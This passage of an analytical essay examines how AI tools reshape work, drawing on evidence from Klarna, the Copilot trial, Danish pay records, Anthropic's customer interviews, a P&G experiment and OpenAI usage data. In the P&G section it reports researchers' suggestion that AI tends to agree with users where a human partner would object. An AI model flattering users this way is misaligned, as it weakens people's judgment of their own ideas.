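Total work falls by a quarter, but the average call takes 50 percent longer and causes 60 percent more strain. If the company still pays bonuses for short calls, everyone will seem slower. The effect on workers depends on staffing. With 20 workers, each has 100 minutes a day away from the phone and less strain overall. With 15, each handles a third more hard calls, with no easy ones in between.

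In the table, a hard call is assumed to be equally tiring whatever comes before it. If the strain of a hard call instead rises from 4 to 5 when there are no easy ones, the total for each of the 20 workers becomes 125, the same as before the chatbot, so the loss of easy calls would cancel out the benefit of the extra free time. With 15 workers, the total for each would be 167.

Research on industrial robots shows that the less favorable outcome can happen. Raconteur reports Nikolova's finding that robots left factory workers with fewer and less interesting tasks, at a more intense pace. Support work may be different, because the calls left over are harder and often more interesting. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* predicts the opposite, that people relieved of minor tasks will give more attention to the important ones and do them better. The quality of the work could improve even if the work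 is more tiring, but the extra attention has to come from the time the chatbot saves, and agents won't have that time if the company cuts its staff in proportion.

Average handling time is also a poor way to judge these systems, because it depends on which queries people still answer. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a request to an AI tool. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes this tool and a service that answers some shoppers directly. The tool should shorten advisers' cases, but the service should raise their average handling time by removing simple cases. The 64 percent in the headline therefore can't show how much either contributed.

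### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced in February 2024 that its new chatbot had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to Klarna figures repeated by OpenAI, which supplied the technology, the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents and matched human agents on customer satisfaction. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, according to the same figures. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot's success seemed to have changed Klarna's hiring, to the disadvantage of everyone but engineers.

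These are company statements about a single month, not results from a controlled comparison. The figure of 700 agents also looks odd. Dividing 2.3 million conversations among 700 people gives each about 3,300. At 11 minutes per conversation, that is about 600 hours, nearly four times what a full-time employee works in a month. The figures can still be consistent if Klarna's staff handled several chats at once, as Alibaba's do, or if the chatbot received queries that people would have finished in much less than 11 minutes. In the second case, easier queries would account for much of the difference between the chatbot's 2 minutes and the staff's 11.

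Klarna could have measured the effect by randomly assigning similar queries to the chatbot or a person and counting how many customers contacted support again. Satisfaction scores are not enough, since ratings at Alibaba improved even though repeat contacts did not fall.

A chatbot doing the work of 700 people is also different from Klarna dismissing 700 people, although a Polish telecom site headlined its article *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees") (Chum, 2026). Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has said that the company's total staff fell by about 40 percent, according to Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026). He attributed this partly to AI and partly to people leaving during a hiring freeze, so the figure does not measure how many jobs the chatbot replaced.

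Chum reports that Klarna later found it needed human experts for complicated cases. The report is thin evidence about what happened inside the company, but the finding is plausible, because a chatbot that handles two-thirds of chats may leave most of the difficult ones to people. That would not mean the chatbot had failed at simple queries, and Klarna still gives routine requests to AI. On November 17, 2026, it opened a new assistant for shopping, bookings and returns to a small group of early users, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). In *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), Klarna promises customers that the assistant "takes the admin off your hands", but this doesn't show what has happened to the work of its support staff.

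### Why novices gained most

The interdependence claim correctly predicts that relationships would change even though the software company did not change the job itself. Customers were more polite and asked for managers less often, and the software took over part of the managers' coaching. But again, the claim does not predict the direction of these changes. Herrmann's prediction of new sub-tasks holds to a small extent. Alibaba's workers had to judge each suggestion, but this took only about six to eight seconds on average, far less time than the phone calls Duke's nurses had to make.

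Some companies use AI assistants to advise support workers, while others use chatbots to replace them in simple chats. These arrangements leave people with very different jobs, which gives some support to the claim that organizations can choose how to arrange work around a technology. However, the companies used different models for different kinds of queries, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference in results comes from how they organized the work.

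The evidence for the joint-design claim is weaker. The software company gained 15 percent from an assistant and three hours of training, without redesigning anyone's job. Similarly, in one version of the pharmacy example, the counting machine raises output even with the old roles. A redesign might have added more to the company's gain.

None of the three claims predicts that novices would gain most. Black and colleagues' model of the CT units, in which a head start in knowledge grows, suggests the opposite. The experts' head start didn't grow at the software company because chats went to whoever was free, so novices got as much practice as experts, and because the assistant gave novices some of the experts' knowledge while they practiced. A better prediction would be that AI narrows the gap between workers when it has learned from the best of them and advises the others on work they still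 do themselves.

A chatbot that takes the easy queries removes some of that practice. A presentation from the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, notes that novices benefit more than experts from AI support, but that AI is also better at simple tasks, which may make entry-level jobs obsolete (ETF, 2025). A new worker at a center with both systems would have good advice from the first day but would start with the hardest calls. The company might also hire fewer new workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe hiring, but they calculated that the software company could handle the same number of issues with 12 percent fewer work hours.

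## AI assistants added to office jobs that stay the same

A customer support worker handles each chat alone, so an AI assistant can speed up the work without anyone else changing how they work. Office work depends more on other people. An analyst spends much of the week on emails, shared documents and meetings, and cannot shorten a meeting unless the other people in it agree. Sociotechnical theorists would therefore expect an AI assistant to help less in office work than in customer support if the employer provides it without changing anyone's job.

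### Microsoft's trial at 66 firms

Microsoft tried this with its own assistant, Copilot, which works inside its programs for email (Outlook), documents (Word) and video meetings (Teams). Copilot can summarize a chain of emails, draft text, or answer a question about the last ten minutes of a meeting. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that ran from September 2023 to October 2024 at 66 large firms. Each firm could buy at most 300 licenses at the time, and agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random among at least twice as many workers. About half of the 7,137 workers received Copilot, and Microsoft tracked both groups for up to 24 weeks afterwards.

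Workers could choose whether to use Copilot, and almost no companies had yet worked out how such tools might change who did which tasks. Over 90 percent of the workers with a license tried it, but the average worker used it in only 41 percent of weeks. Microsoft's software recorded when people opened emails, joined meetings and edited documents. The researchers could not see the contents, so they could measure how people spent their time but not how good their work was.

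| | Before | Effect of a license | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | down 1.3 | down 3.6 |
| Hours a week on email outside the working day | 2.2 | down 0.3 | down 0.8 |
| Hours a week in long blocks without email | 26.2 | up 1.4 | up 4.0 |
| Email conversations answered a week | 13.6 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Hours a week in Teams meetings | 5.2 | no clear change | no clear change |
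| Days to finish a document with several authors | 12.0 | down 1.7 | down 3.0 |
| Days to finish a document with one author | 6.6 | no clear change | no clear change |

The license effect is an average over everyone who received Copilot, including those who ignored it. The last column estimates the effect on workers whom the license led to use Copilot in at least half the weeks. The figures imply that about 36 percent of license holders were in this group, so the estimate is 1.3 hours divided by 0.36, or 3.6 hours. This assumes that occasional users saved no time. If they saved some, regular users saved less than 3.6 hours.

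The way Microsoft measured email time may also exaggerate the savings. A session started when a worker opened an email, so time spent reading a Copilot summary instead might not have counted. Workers with a license did open about 5 percent fewer emails. The "long blocks" are periods of at least half an hour without email, and nobody knows whether workers used them to concentrate. But the drop in email time appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial, and workers still answered as many conversations as before, so they probably did save some time.

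### Habits that other people have to change

Dillon and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing habits that workers can change alone from habits they can change only if colleagues change too. Workers can reorganize their own inboxes, but they need colleagues to agree to shorter meetings or to a different main author for a report. Workers used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program, yet they spent as long in meetings as before.

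Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, suggest another possible explanation for the meetings. People might respond to more effective meetings by moving more work into them, such as brainstorming, which would cancel out any time saved. The mix of meetings should then have changed, but it hardly did, apart from a rise in large meetings that was concentrated in the first month, probably because many firms were running Copilot training. Workers with a license also became slightly more likely to join meetings late or leave early, which they could do on their own. This favors the first explanation, although the data can't show whether people used the same meeting time differently.

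The documents that people finished sooner with Copilot were those with several authors, which should be the hardest for one person to speed up. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers may have been more comfortable using Copilot to keep up with colleagues' edits than to write text. One person with a better tool can shorten a shared job if the delay was at that person's own step. The effect therefore depends on whether other people have to agree to the change, not on whether they are involved in the work.

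If coordination is the obstacle, Copilot should help workers more when their colleagues also have it. The median worker had only one close colleague with a license. Dillon and colleagues compared workers above and below that level and found no significant differences. Workers above it finished shared documents about 54 hours sooner with Copilot, and those below it about 18 hours sooner, but the gap could be chance. Even in the group above the median, only 37 percent of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the trial cannot show what happens when a whole team gets it.

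Workers with a license used Copilot in 6 percent of weeks at one firm and 75 percent at another. The firm people worked for explained about 26 percent of the variation in their use, compared with 12 percent for their earlier work habits and less than 5 percent for their industry. This gives some support to the choice claim, since the tool was the same everywhere. But nobody recorded what the high-use firms did differently. They may have trained people better or had more work that suited Copilot.

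### New tasks and the same pay in Denmark

The Copilot trial did not measure whether workers who saved time earned more. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of Danish workers to official monthly records of their pay and hours. The latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They worked in 11 occupations where AI chatbots were likely to matter most, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development.

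Workers used chatbots much more where employers encouraged their use. Where employers did nothing, about 40 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7 percent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93 percent had used one and 28 percent did so daily, and 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. However, employers did not introduce these measures at random, and may have encouraged chatbots most where they were already useful.

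Most chatbot users had taken on no new tasks because of AI. About 8 percent had new tasks where their employer did nothing, and about 17 percent where it was active. Some drafted new kinds of content. Others checked the quality of AI output or wrote rules for using it, which is the kind of integration work Herrmann predicted. Chatbots also created new tasks for some people who had never used one.

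Most users (85 percent) put the time they saved into other parts of their job. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after the tools arrived, and estimated effects on pay and recorded hours that were close to zero. The study rules out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after the launch of ChatGPT. The 2025 version ruled out effects above 1 percent, according to FlowingData (2025), so the newer estimate is slightly less precise, but the conclusion is similar. A few adopters moved into better-paid occupations, but not enough to raise average pay.

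Workers could have received a small pay rise even with an average effect below 2 percent. Suppose that, at the workplaces with the most support, the 19 percent saved exactly an hour of a 7.5-hour day and everyone else saved nothing. The average saving would be 2.5 percent. If employers passed on half of it, pay would rise by about 1.3 percent, which is too little for the study to rule out. However, Humlum and Vestergaard also found no rise among daily users, workers who reported substantial productivity gains, or those with new AI-related tasks, and a rise should have been easier to see in these groups. Workers who took on checking and rule-writing apparently did so for the same money, which is hard to reconcile with Cherns's principle that rewards should match the way work is organized.

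Humlum and Vestergaard's records of company revenue stop in 2022, so the study cannot show whether employers gained. Encouraging people to use a chatbot, even with training, also does not redesign their jobs. The study therefore provides evidence on what workers received from the tools, but it does not test whether designing jobs and tools together improves performance.

### What Anthropic's customers changed

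Reorganization is more prominent in *Working with AI*, which Anthropic's economics team published on November 23, 2026. The team conducted 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Anthropic's Claude models. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces.

AI Founders' *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026) reports on interviews covering nearly 300 uses of AI. The least valuable were mostly simple tools, such as help with presentations, that left the working day unchanged. An operations director at a hotel services company gave a reason that also fits the Copilot trial: "The individual doesn't have the authority to change the work."

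*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, retells many of the report's cases. At a construction company, project managers used to phone every site each morning and write up a daily report for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the managers spend the time talking to clients about more important problems. Some companies went further and merged several specialists' roles into one. An equipment manufacturer, by contrast, found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them.

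Another company introduced an AI tool for approving documents and hoped to double its reviewers' output. Some reviewers could now finish a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade reviewers to accept twice the caseload and considered giving them gift cards. A sociotechnical designer would have settled what reviewers would get in return before introducing the tool. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an account of the interviews in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes companies that built working tools and then shelved them because staff objected or the work was unevenly shared, including one law firm that went back to its old process.

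AI also created a good deal of extra work. At some companies, heavy users sent the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions at a time, which colleagues called "Claude grenades". Too much output to review was the most common obstacle, with 49 mentions, followed by employee resistance with 43 and the need for expert review and testing with 42. Anthropic has this problem too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

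### Who received the benefits

Where interviewees said whether a use of AI had paid off and how, the main results were:

| Result | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| More or better output, including new products | 55% |
| Lower costs | 19% |
| Less tedious work for employees | 6% |
| More rest for employees | 1% |
| No business value | 19% |

In about a quarter of the uses with no business value, the time that people spent on review had eaten up the savings.

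The 1 percent is probably too low, because workers have a reason to hide free time. One executive found that employees were hiding how much time AI saved them so they could spend ten hours a week walking their dogs. A legal assistant whose AI-drafted letters impressed two partners refused to share the method with anyone. When people expect that sharing an improvement will bring them more work or lose them an advantage, they keep it to themselves, and the company never learns which methods are worth spreading. The figures also count uses rather than money, so they do not show how the total gains were divided.

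According to a chatbot's summary of the report in De Villa (2026), *Anthropic describes current organizational situations*, about two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Some did not replace people who left, but more were growing while adding fewer staff than they once would have. Only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off, while five had pushed out employees who refused to use AI. Nine had cut contracts for outside work, much of it overseas, and one financial company dropped more than 100 foreign contractors. Ten were hiring more, mainly for IT support and to put AI into use.

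This looks very different from Denmark, where workplaces that encouraged chatbots showed no unusual change in employment or hiring, even of people early in their careers. Part of the reason is probably that the Danish records end in December 2024, and the AI systems that companies used in 2026 could do far more. The evidence also differs, because Humlum and Vestergaard counted jobs at workplaces with and without chatbot initiatives, while Anthropic asked people how much their companies would have hired without AI. Those interviewees may blame AI for a slowdown that has other causes.

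### Why the reorganized uses might have done better anyway

Anthropic's main finding matches what the joint-design claim predicts, but it is weak evidence for it. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose companies for their range, not to represent the economy. Only some of the companies they approached agreed to take part. Interviewees also judged the value of each use themselves, and a manager who has spent a year pushing through a difficult reorganization has a motive to believe it was worth it.

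Even if the figures are accurate, the link could have several causes. Well-run companies may be better both at reorganizing and at making money from software. Companies may also reorganize around a tool after it has proved valuable. Large projects also involve both more change and more money. An agent that handles a whole department's reports will be worth more than a slide-making tool, however the department organizes its work.

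Anthropic also sells the technology, so it benefits if disappointing results are attributed to how customers organize their work. The finding may still be right, and the company did publish awkward results about hiring and workers' small share of the benefits. Researchers without a product to sell have begun similar work. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), from a working group at MIT, draws on more than twenty companies to describe how experiments with generative AI changed workers' roles. More case studies would show whether the pattern is common, but showing that reorganizing causes the gains would take an experiment.

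### A test with five groups

None of the cases so far includes a comparison that changes the tool and the jobs separately. Suppose an insurance company has many similar teams that settle claims. It randomly assigns whole teams to five groups, since people on the same team can't have different meetings or hand-offs. The figures below are invented.

| Group | AI assistant | Jobs | Output per team |
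|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Unchanged | 100 |
| B | Yes | Unchanged | 108 |
| C | No | General redesign | 104 |
| D | Yes | General redesign | 115 |
| E | Yes | Redesign fitted to the assistant | 122 |

The general redesign is one the company would consider even without AI, such as letting a team settle a claim from start to finish. The fitted redesign accounts for the assistant's strengths and weaknesses. For example, it might let the assistant draft routine decisions, assign two people to check them, and have juniors write some decisions themselves so that they learn to spot errors.

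The assistant alone adds 8 and the general redesign alone adds 4, so together they should add 12 if neither affects the other. They add 15, so each makes the other slightly more useful. If group D had reached only 112, it would still have outperformed B and C, but the only advantage of making both changes at once would have been getting the full benefit sooner.

Groups D and E both get the assistant and new jobs, but only E's jobs are planned around the assistant. Comparing the groups tests whether it helps to design the jobs and the assistant together. Beekun's meta-analysis did not make this distinction. If E did no better than D, the strongest version of the joint-design claim would fail in this company.

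If output varies between teams with a standard deviation of 10 points, a company needs about 32 teams in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 7-point difference between D and E. For the same chance of detecting the extra 3 points in group D, it needs about 350 teams in each of the first four groups, because the effect is smaller and the estimate combines four uncertain averages instead of two. A company with 100 teams should therefore drop C and concentrate on B, D and E.

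The company would have to settle both redesigns and the length of the trial in advance, and keep every team on the same version of the assistant. A year would be better than the 24 weeks of the Copilot trial, since new roles take time to learn. The company should also measure errors, pay, job satisfaction and the time that other departments spend on the teams' output. If a claims handler saves 20 minutes with a long AI-written memo and five colleagues each need 10 extra minutes to read it, the company loses half an hour even though the handler's figures improve.

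The Copilot trial used part of this design. It randomly assigned the tool to workers at dozens of firms, which corresponds to groups A and B, and compared workers with more and fewer colleagues who had it. But it assigned licenses to individuals, let the firms decide how many colleagues had the tool, and did not vary anyone's job. A new trial on that scale could assign the assistant to whole teams and have half of them redesign their meetings and responsibilities around it.

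## Specialists taking on each other's tasks

The Copilot trial measured how AI changed the time people spent on their existing work. AI can also help people do tasks normally done by a colleague with different training. If a marketer can get a workable package design from an AI tool, a company has less reason to pair marketers with engineers, and it may eventually merge some of their jobs.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea at Procter & Gamble (P&G), which makes diapers, razors and toothpaste. New products there usually start with a very small team of commercial staff and research and development (R&D) staff. Executives told the researchers that the two groups struggled to find time to meet and had different cultures.

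### Four ways to design a product

Between May and July 2024, 791 P&G employees each spent a day in an online workshop working on a real problem from their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial and one R&D specialist, who met by video. Employees with AI got an hour of training in how to use it.

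Everyone started with five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts with business and technical backgrounds then scored each proposal's quality from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or whether AI had helped. On average, more than three experts scored each proposal.

The results below come from the later journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*. Differences in quality and emotions are in standard deviations, relative to people who worked alone without AI.

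| | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality | 0 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Share of proposals in the top tenth | 5.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Words per proposal | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |
| Change in positive emotions during the task | 0 | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |
| Change in negative emotions during the task | 0 | no clear difference | −0.23 | −0.24 |

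One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Compared with the work of people alone without AI, experts scored the work of people alone with AI about 10 percent higher and that of pairs without AI about 6 percent higher. It is less certain that AI helped pairs, because the difference between pairs with and without it could be due to chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that about 60 percent of AI's benefit to people working alone came from providing what a colleague would have, because AI raised their scores by 0.37 but raised pairs' scores by only 0.15. They call this estimate indicative, and it is very rough, because the share would be 100 percent if the true gain for pairs were zero, and zero if that gain were 0.37.

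Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues take as a sign that human teamwork and AI may be especially powerful together. But a pair uses two people's time, so a hundred employees working in pairs with AI would produce 50 proposals, 7.5 of them in the top tenth. The same hundred working alone with AI would produce 100 proposals, 7.7 of them in the top tenth. The advantage of pairs therefore disappears when a company measures top proposals per person, although somebody then has to read twice as many proposals to find the good ones.

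AI also saved time. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a summary on One Useful Thing by Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, puts the saving at 12 to 16 percent, though the journal version leaves speed out of its main results. The time was saved in writing the proposals, and their readers had more than twice as many words to read.

Employees with AI became more enthusiastic and less anxious during the task than those working alone without it. Some of this difference could be due to novelty, and some to disappointment among those without AI. Employees had signed up for the workshop partly to learn about generative AI, so those who spent the day without it may have been disappointed even though the researchers did not tell them about the other groups.

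### Why the specialists' proposals became alike

Without AI, R&D specialists working alone proposed more technical ideas, and commercial specialists proposed more market-focused ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. Employees who rarely worked on new products scored 0.32 standard deviations higher with AI than similar employees without it. Having a partner with equally little experience made almost no difference for them.

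*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes AI as bridging the gap between the two professions, much as a colleague would. In its discussion, the journal version states that pairs without AI produced more balanced proposals, but its own analysis shows that these proposals clustered at the technical and commercial ends, probably because one partner dominated. Pairs with AI produced more proposals in the middle, so AI may have bridged a gap that human pairs had not managed to bridge in a day.

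Another explanation is that both kinds of specialist submitted balanced proposals because the AI wrote them that way. Many kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences, and proposals made with AI were more similar to one another in meaning. This does not prove that the specialists copied blindly, since people can think hard about a tool's sentences before using them. But a commercial specialist who submits a sound technical proposal has not necessarily learned enough to defend it to an engineer. The experts also found proposals made with AI no more feasible than those made without it, although feasibility is where borrowed technical knowledge ought to help most.

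AI users were worse at judging their own ideas. Pairs without AI chose the best of their five ideas about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for people with AI and 20 percent for a random choice. The ideas AI users chose were still better on average, because AI had improved all five. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to agree with people, whereas a human partner objects.

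A one-day exercise can show that specialists are able to produce each other's kind of proposal, but not whether they would keep doing so or whether their employer would let them. The partners hardly knew each other, and nobody's pay, title or department changed. None of them had to build the product, fix it when the first version failed or explain delays to a factory. A permanent role includes those responsibilities, which are often why a specialist is needed.

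### Tasks that ChatGPT users borrow

OpenAI has several months of records on how people use ChatGPT at work. In *Work at the Frontier*, the company's first report on the subject, Chin and Richmond (2026) sorted work-related messages into generic tasks, tasks from the user's own occupation and tasks from other occupations. They used O*NET, a US government database that lists the typical tasks of each occupation. A designer's request for help with a sales pitch, for example, would count as a task from another occupation.

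Tasks from other occupations made up 16.8 percent of all work-related messages and 43.5 percent of those that belonged to a particular occupation. These figures imply that about 61 percent of work-related messages were generic. The 43.5 percent figure, which Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) rounded to 44 percent, therefore excludes most work-related messages. However, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that measures based on chat records tend to label too many chats as generic. Some of the 61 percent may therefore be specialist work, either from the user's own occupation or from another.

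Designers seem to be picking up other people's work faster than others are picking up design. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* reports that about 35 percent of designers' messages involved other occupations' tasks, while design tasks made up only 1.7 percent of other workers' messages. The share for engineers was lower, at 18.5 percent, and engineering tasks made up 7.4 percent of other workers' messages.

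In September, OpenAI published the follow-up study, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), which examined whether people returned to these tasks. It covered more than 1.5 million messages that American users sent between April and July 2026, according to *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. OpenAI identified users' occupations from the role or department they gave when signing up for its business product.

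If a worker had used ChatGPT for a particular outside task one month, the chance of seeing the same task again the next month was 23.6 percent. For similar workers who had not used it for that task, the chance was 8.4 percent. Repeat use after a first attempt varied greatly:

| Outside task | Repeated the next month |
|---|---|
| Communicating with clients | 54.1% |
| Writing advertising or promotional copy | 44.2% |
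| Making marketing materials | 37.3% |
| Explaining financial information to clients | 15.0% |
| Presenting business information | 14.9% |
| Legal research | 9.9% |

财联社 suggests that people return to tasks where a mistake does little harm. That may be part of the reason, but people also need to write to clients far more often than look up the law. A worker who has two legal questions a year and uses ChatGPT for both would rarely show up as a repeat user.

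OpenAI also followed about 6,200 workers over the four months. Outside tasks that they had tried before rose from 13.1 percent of their AI work in April to 25.9 percent in July. Some of this increase comes from the measurement method, because a worker's list of tried tasks can only grow, and more outside tasks will therefore count as familiar each month even if the worker's habits stay the same. The comparison between 23.6 and 8.4 percent is better evidence, but a designer at a small company may have been writing to clients for years, in which case ChatGPT is a new way of doing an old duty. According to Axios, OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish old duties from new ones in their data.

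There was weak evidence that tasks spread between colleagues. Workers took up a given task outside their specialty in 3.1 percent of cases where a colleague already used AI for it, and in 2.5 percent of cases where no colleague did. This difference may simply be because people in the same workplace have similar needs.

Repeatedly doing new tasks would not by itself amount to a changed job. A marketer's role changes when the manager expects the marketer to check contracts, holds the marketer responsible for errors in them and perhaps stops sending them to the lawyer. Chat records don't show these changes. OpenAI writes only that jobs "could broaden" if the new activities become regular responsibilities. To find out whether they have, a researcher would need job descriptions, performance reviews and information about the lawyer's work. If the lawyer still spends as much time on contracts, the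 company has added to the marketer's work without reducing the lawyer's.

Freelance work offers slightly better evidence, because a client has to write down what a project includes. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways in AI-related postings, which also had larger budgets. But a client who combines tasks for a temporary project has not necessarily reorganized any permanent jobs.

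### Why AI takes over neighboring steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, offer an economic theory of which pieces of work a company will hand to AI together. They treat production as a fixed sequence of required steps. A person can do a step by hand, or the AI can do it and a person checks the result, with the AI trying again until the result is right. They assume the AI's time costs nothing, so the company considers only human time.

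Suppose that telling the AI what to do and checking the result takes C minutes, and that the AI succeeds with probability p. On average it needs 1/p attempts, so:

Human time for one step = C / p

When the AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result. The paper calls this a chain. Every step has to succeed for that last result to be right, so the probabilities multiply:

Human time for a chain = C for the last step / (p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ)

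A longer chain fails more often but still needs only one check per attempt. The paper assumes that failures are independent and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. The second assumption is optimistic, but the argument still works if each added step slightly increases the checking time.

This can lead a company to give AI a step that people do better. In the paper's main example, the middle of three steps takes a person 6 minutes. AI would take 11.7 minutes on that step alone, because each attempt takes 3.5 minutes and only 30 percent succeed. But AI succeeds at the first and last steps 95 and 90 percent of the time, and checking the last step takes 4 minutes. If AI does all three in a row and only the last is checked, the work takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. Choosing the better worker for each step separately would take 35.4 minutes, mainly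 because the first step takes 25 minutes when done separately, whether by a person or by AI.

The order of the steps therefore matters as well as their difficulty. Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* describes the paper's comparison of a teacher with a tutor. Both explain things, but a teacher prepares material in advance, so AI can do several stages together. A tutor has to react to the student every few minutes, which repeatedly interrupts the chain of AI steps.

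The model also explains why better AI might change little for years and then a great deal at once. If the AI's success rate at each of five steps rises from 80 to 90 percent, a single step needs 11 percent fewer attempts, but a five-step chain needs 44 percent fewer. A company may save little until a long chain becomes cheaper than its current arrangement, and then have a reason to move several steps to AI together.

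### A report that two people used to write

An invented example shows how this could affect jobs. A company produces a monthly report on what its customers think. An analyst chooses and analyzes the data, then explains the results to a writer, who drafts the report and presents it to managers. Each attempt by the AI has an 80 percent chance of success, whether at the analysis or the draft. Requesting and checking each attempt takes a person 24 minutes for the analysis and 16 minutes for the draft.

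| Minutes of human time | No AI | AI analyzes | AI does both, two checks | AI does both, one check | One check, one job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Analyzing, or checking the analysis | 120 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-off between the two people | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Drafting, or checking the draft | 90 | 90 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Presenting | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
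| Total | 290 | 200 | 130 | 105 | 85 |

When the AI does only the analysis, the two jobs stay much as they were. The analyst checks the result and still has to explain it to the writer. When the AI also writes the draft, nobody checks the analysis separately. Checking the draft then takes 25 minutes instead of 20, because the AI has to get both steps right, which it does 64 percent of the time. Two people sharing the work still need a hand-off, perhaps when the analyst tells the writer which data to use, but no hand-off is needed if one person chooses the data, checks the report and presents it.

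Whether the company should merge the jobs depends on pay, because in the model a job that requires more skills pays a higher wage. Without AI, merging would cut the total only from 290 minutes to 270, so it would save money only if the new job's hourly wage were less than about 7 percent above the old ones. With the chain, merging cuts the total from 105 minutes to 85, and the company could pay up to 24 percent more per hour. The limit is higher because the hand-off takes as long as before but is now a much larger share of the total.

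AI can also weaken the case for merging jobs. If a clear AI summary cuts the hand-off from 20 minutes to 5, two people would need 90 minutes and one would need 85. The company could then afford to pay only 6 percent more for the merged job. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that AI's effect on the breadth of jobs is ambiguous. Their model predicts which steps AI will do together, but companies have to measure their own wages and hand-offs before they can use it to decide whether to merge jobs.

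The evidence for the first part is fairly good, though none of it shows companies merging jobs. Demirer and colleagues combined O*NET, records of how people use Anthropic's AI, and descriptions of business processes that list the steps in order. The steps that AI did were next to one another far more often than chance would produce. That could be only because neighboring steps resemble each other, so the researchers also compared similar steps in different processes. AI was more likely to do a step where it also did the steps around it. For occupations without a documented order, the researchers used one generated by a language model. That evidence is weaker, although the generated order largely agreed with real records where they could check.

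### What an economist's joint design leaves out

The model has much in common with sociotechnical theory. In the short run, a company in the model chooses how to use AI while jobs stay fixed. In the long run, it chooses both how to use AI and how to design jobs, which the paper calls "joint optimization", apparently without taking the phrase from Emery. Demirer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2026) that gave startups the same AI tools and training and varied only what their founders learned about reorganizing work around AI. They say its result fits the pattern that technology brings benefits mainly when organizations change too. The experiment comes closer to testing joint design than anything in the Copilot trial, though founders who learned about reorganizing did not necessarily do it.

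The model's company minimizes its labor costs, while joint optimization in the Tavistock tradition also aims at good jobs. In the example, the merged job might be more interesting because one person follows the report from start to finish, or it might consist mostly of checking a machine's output. The model treats these jobs as equally good if they cost the same.

It also takes the cost of a hand-off as given, although in Durham that cost depended partly on how the miners were paid. A company with expensive hand-offs might therefore do better to change what it pays people for than to merge their jobs. The composite miners did both without new technology.

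Professional boundaries appear in the model only as a cost that a manager can weigh. At Barley's Suburban hospital, embarrassment helped keep radiologists away from the scanner, although dividing the steps efficiently would have had them working with the technologists. A researcher could add embarrassment to the model as another hand-off cost, but it would explain nothing unless the researcher measured it before seeing how the hospital divided the work. The law can also prevent a merger. If only a pharmacist may sign off a prescription, a pharmacy owner could not give that step to an assistant, however cheaply the assistant could check an AI system's work.

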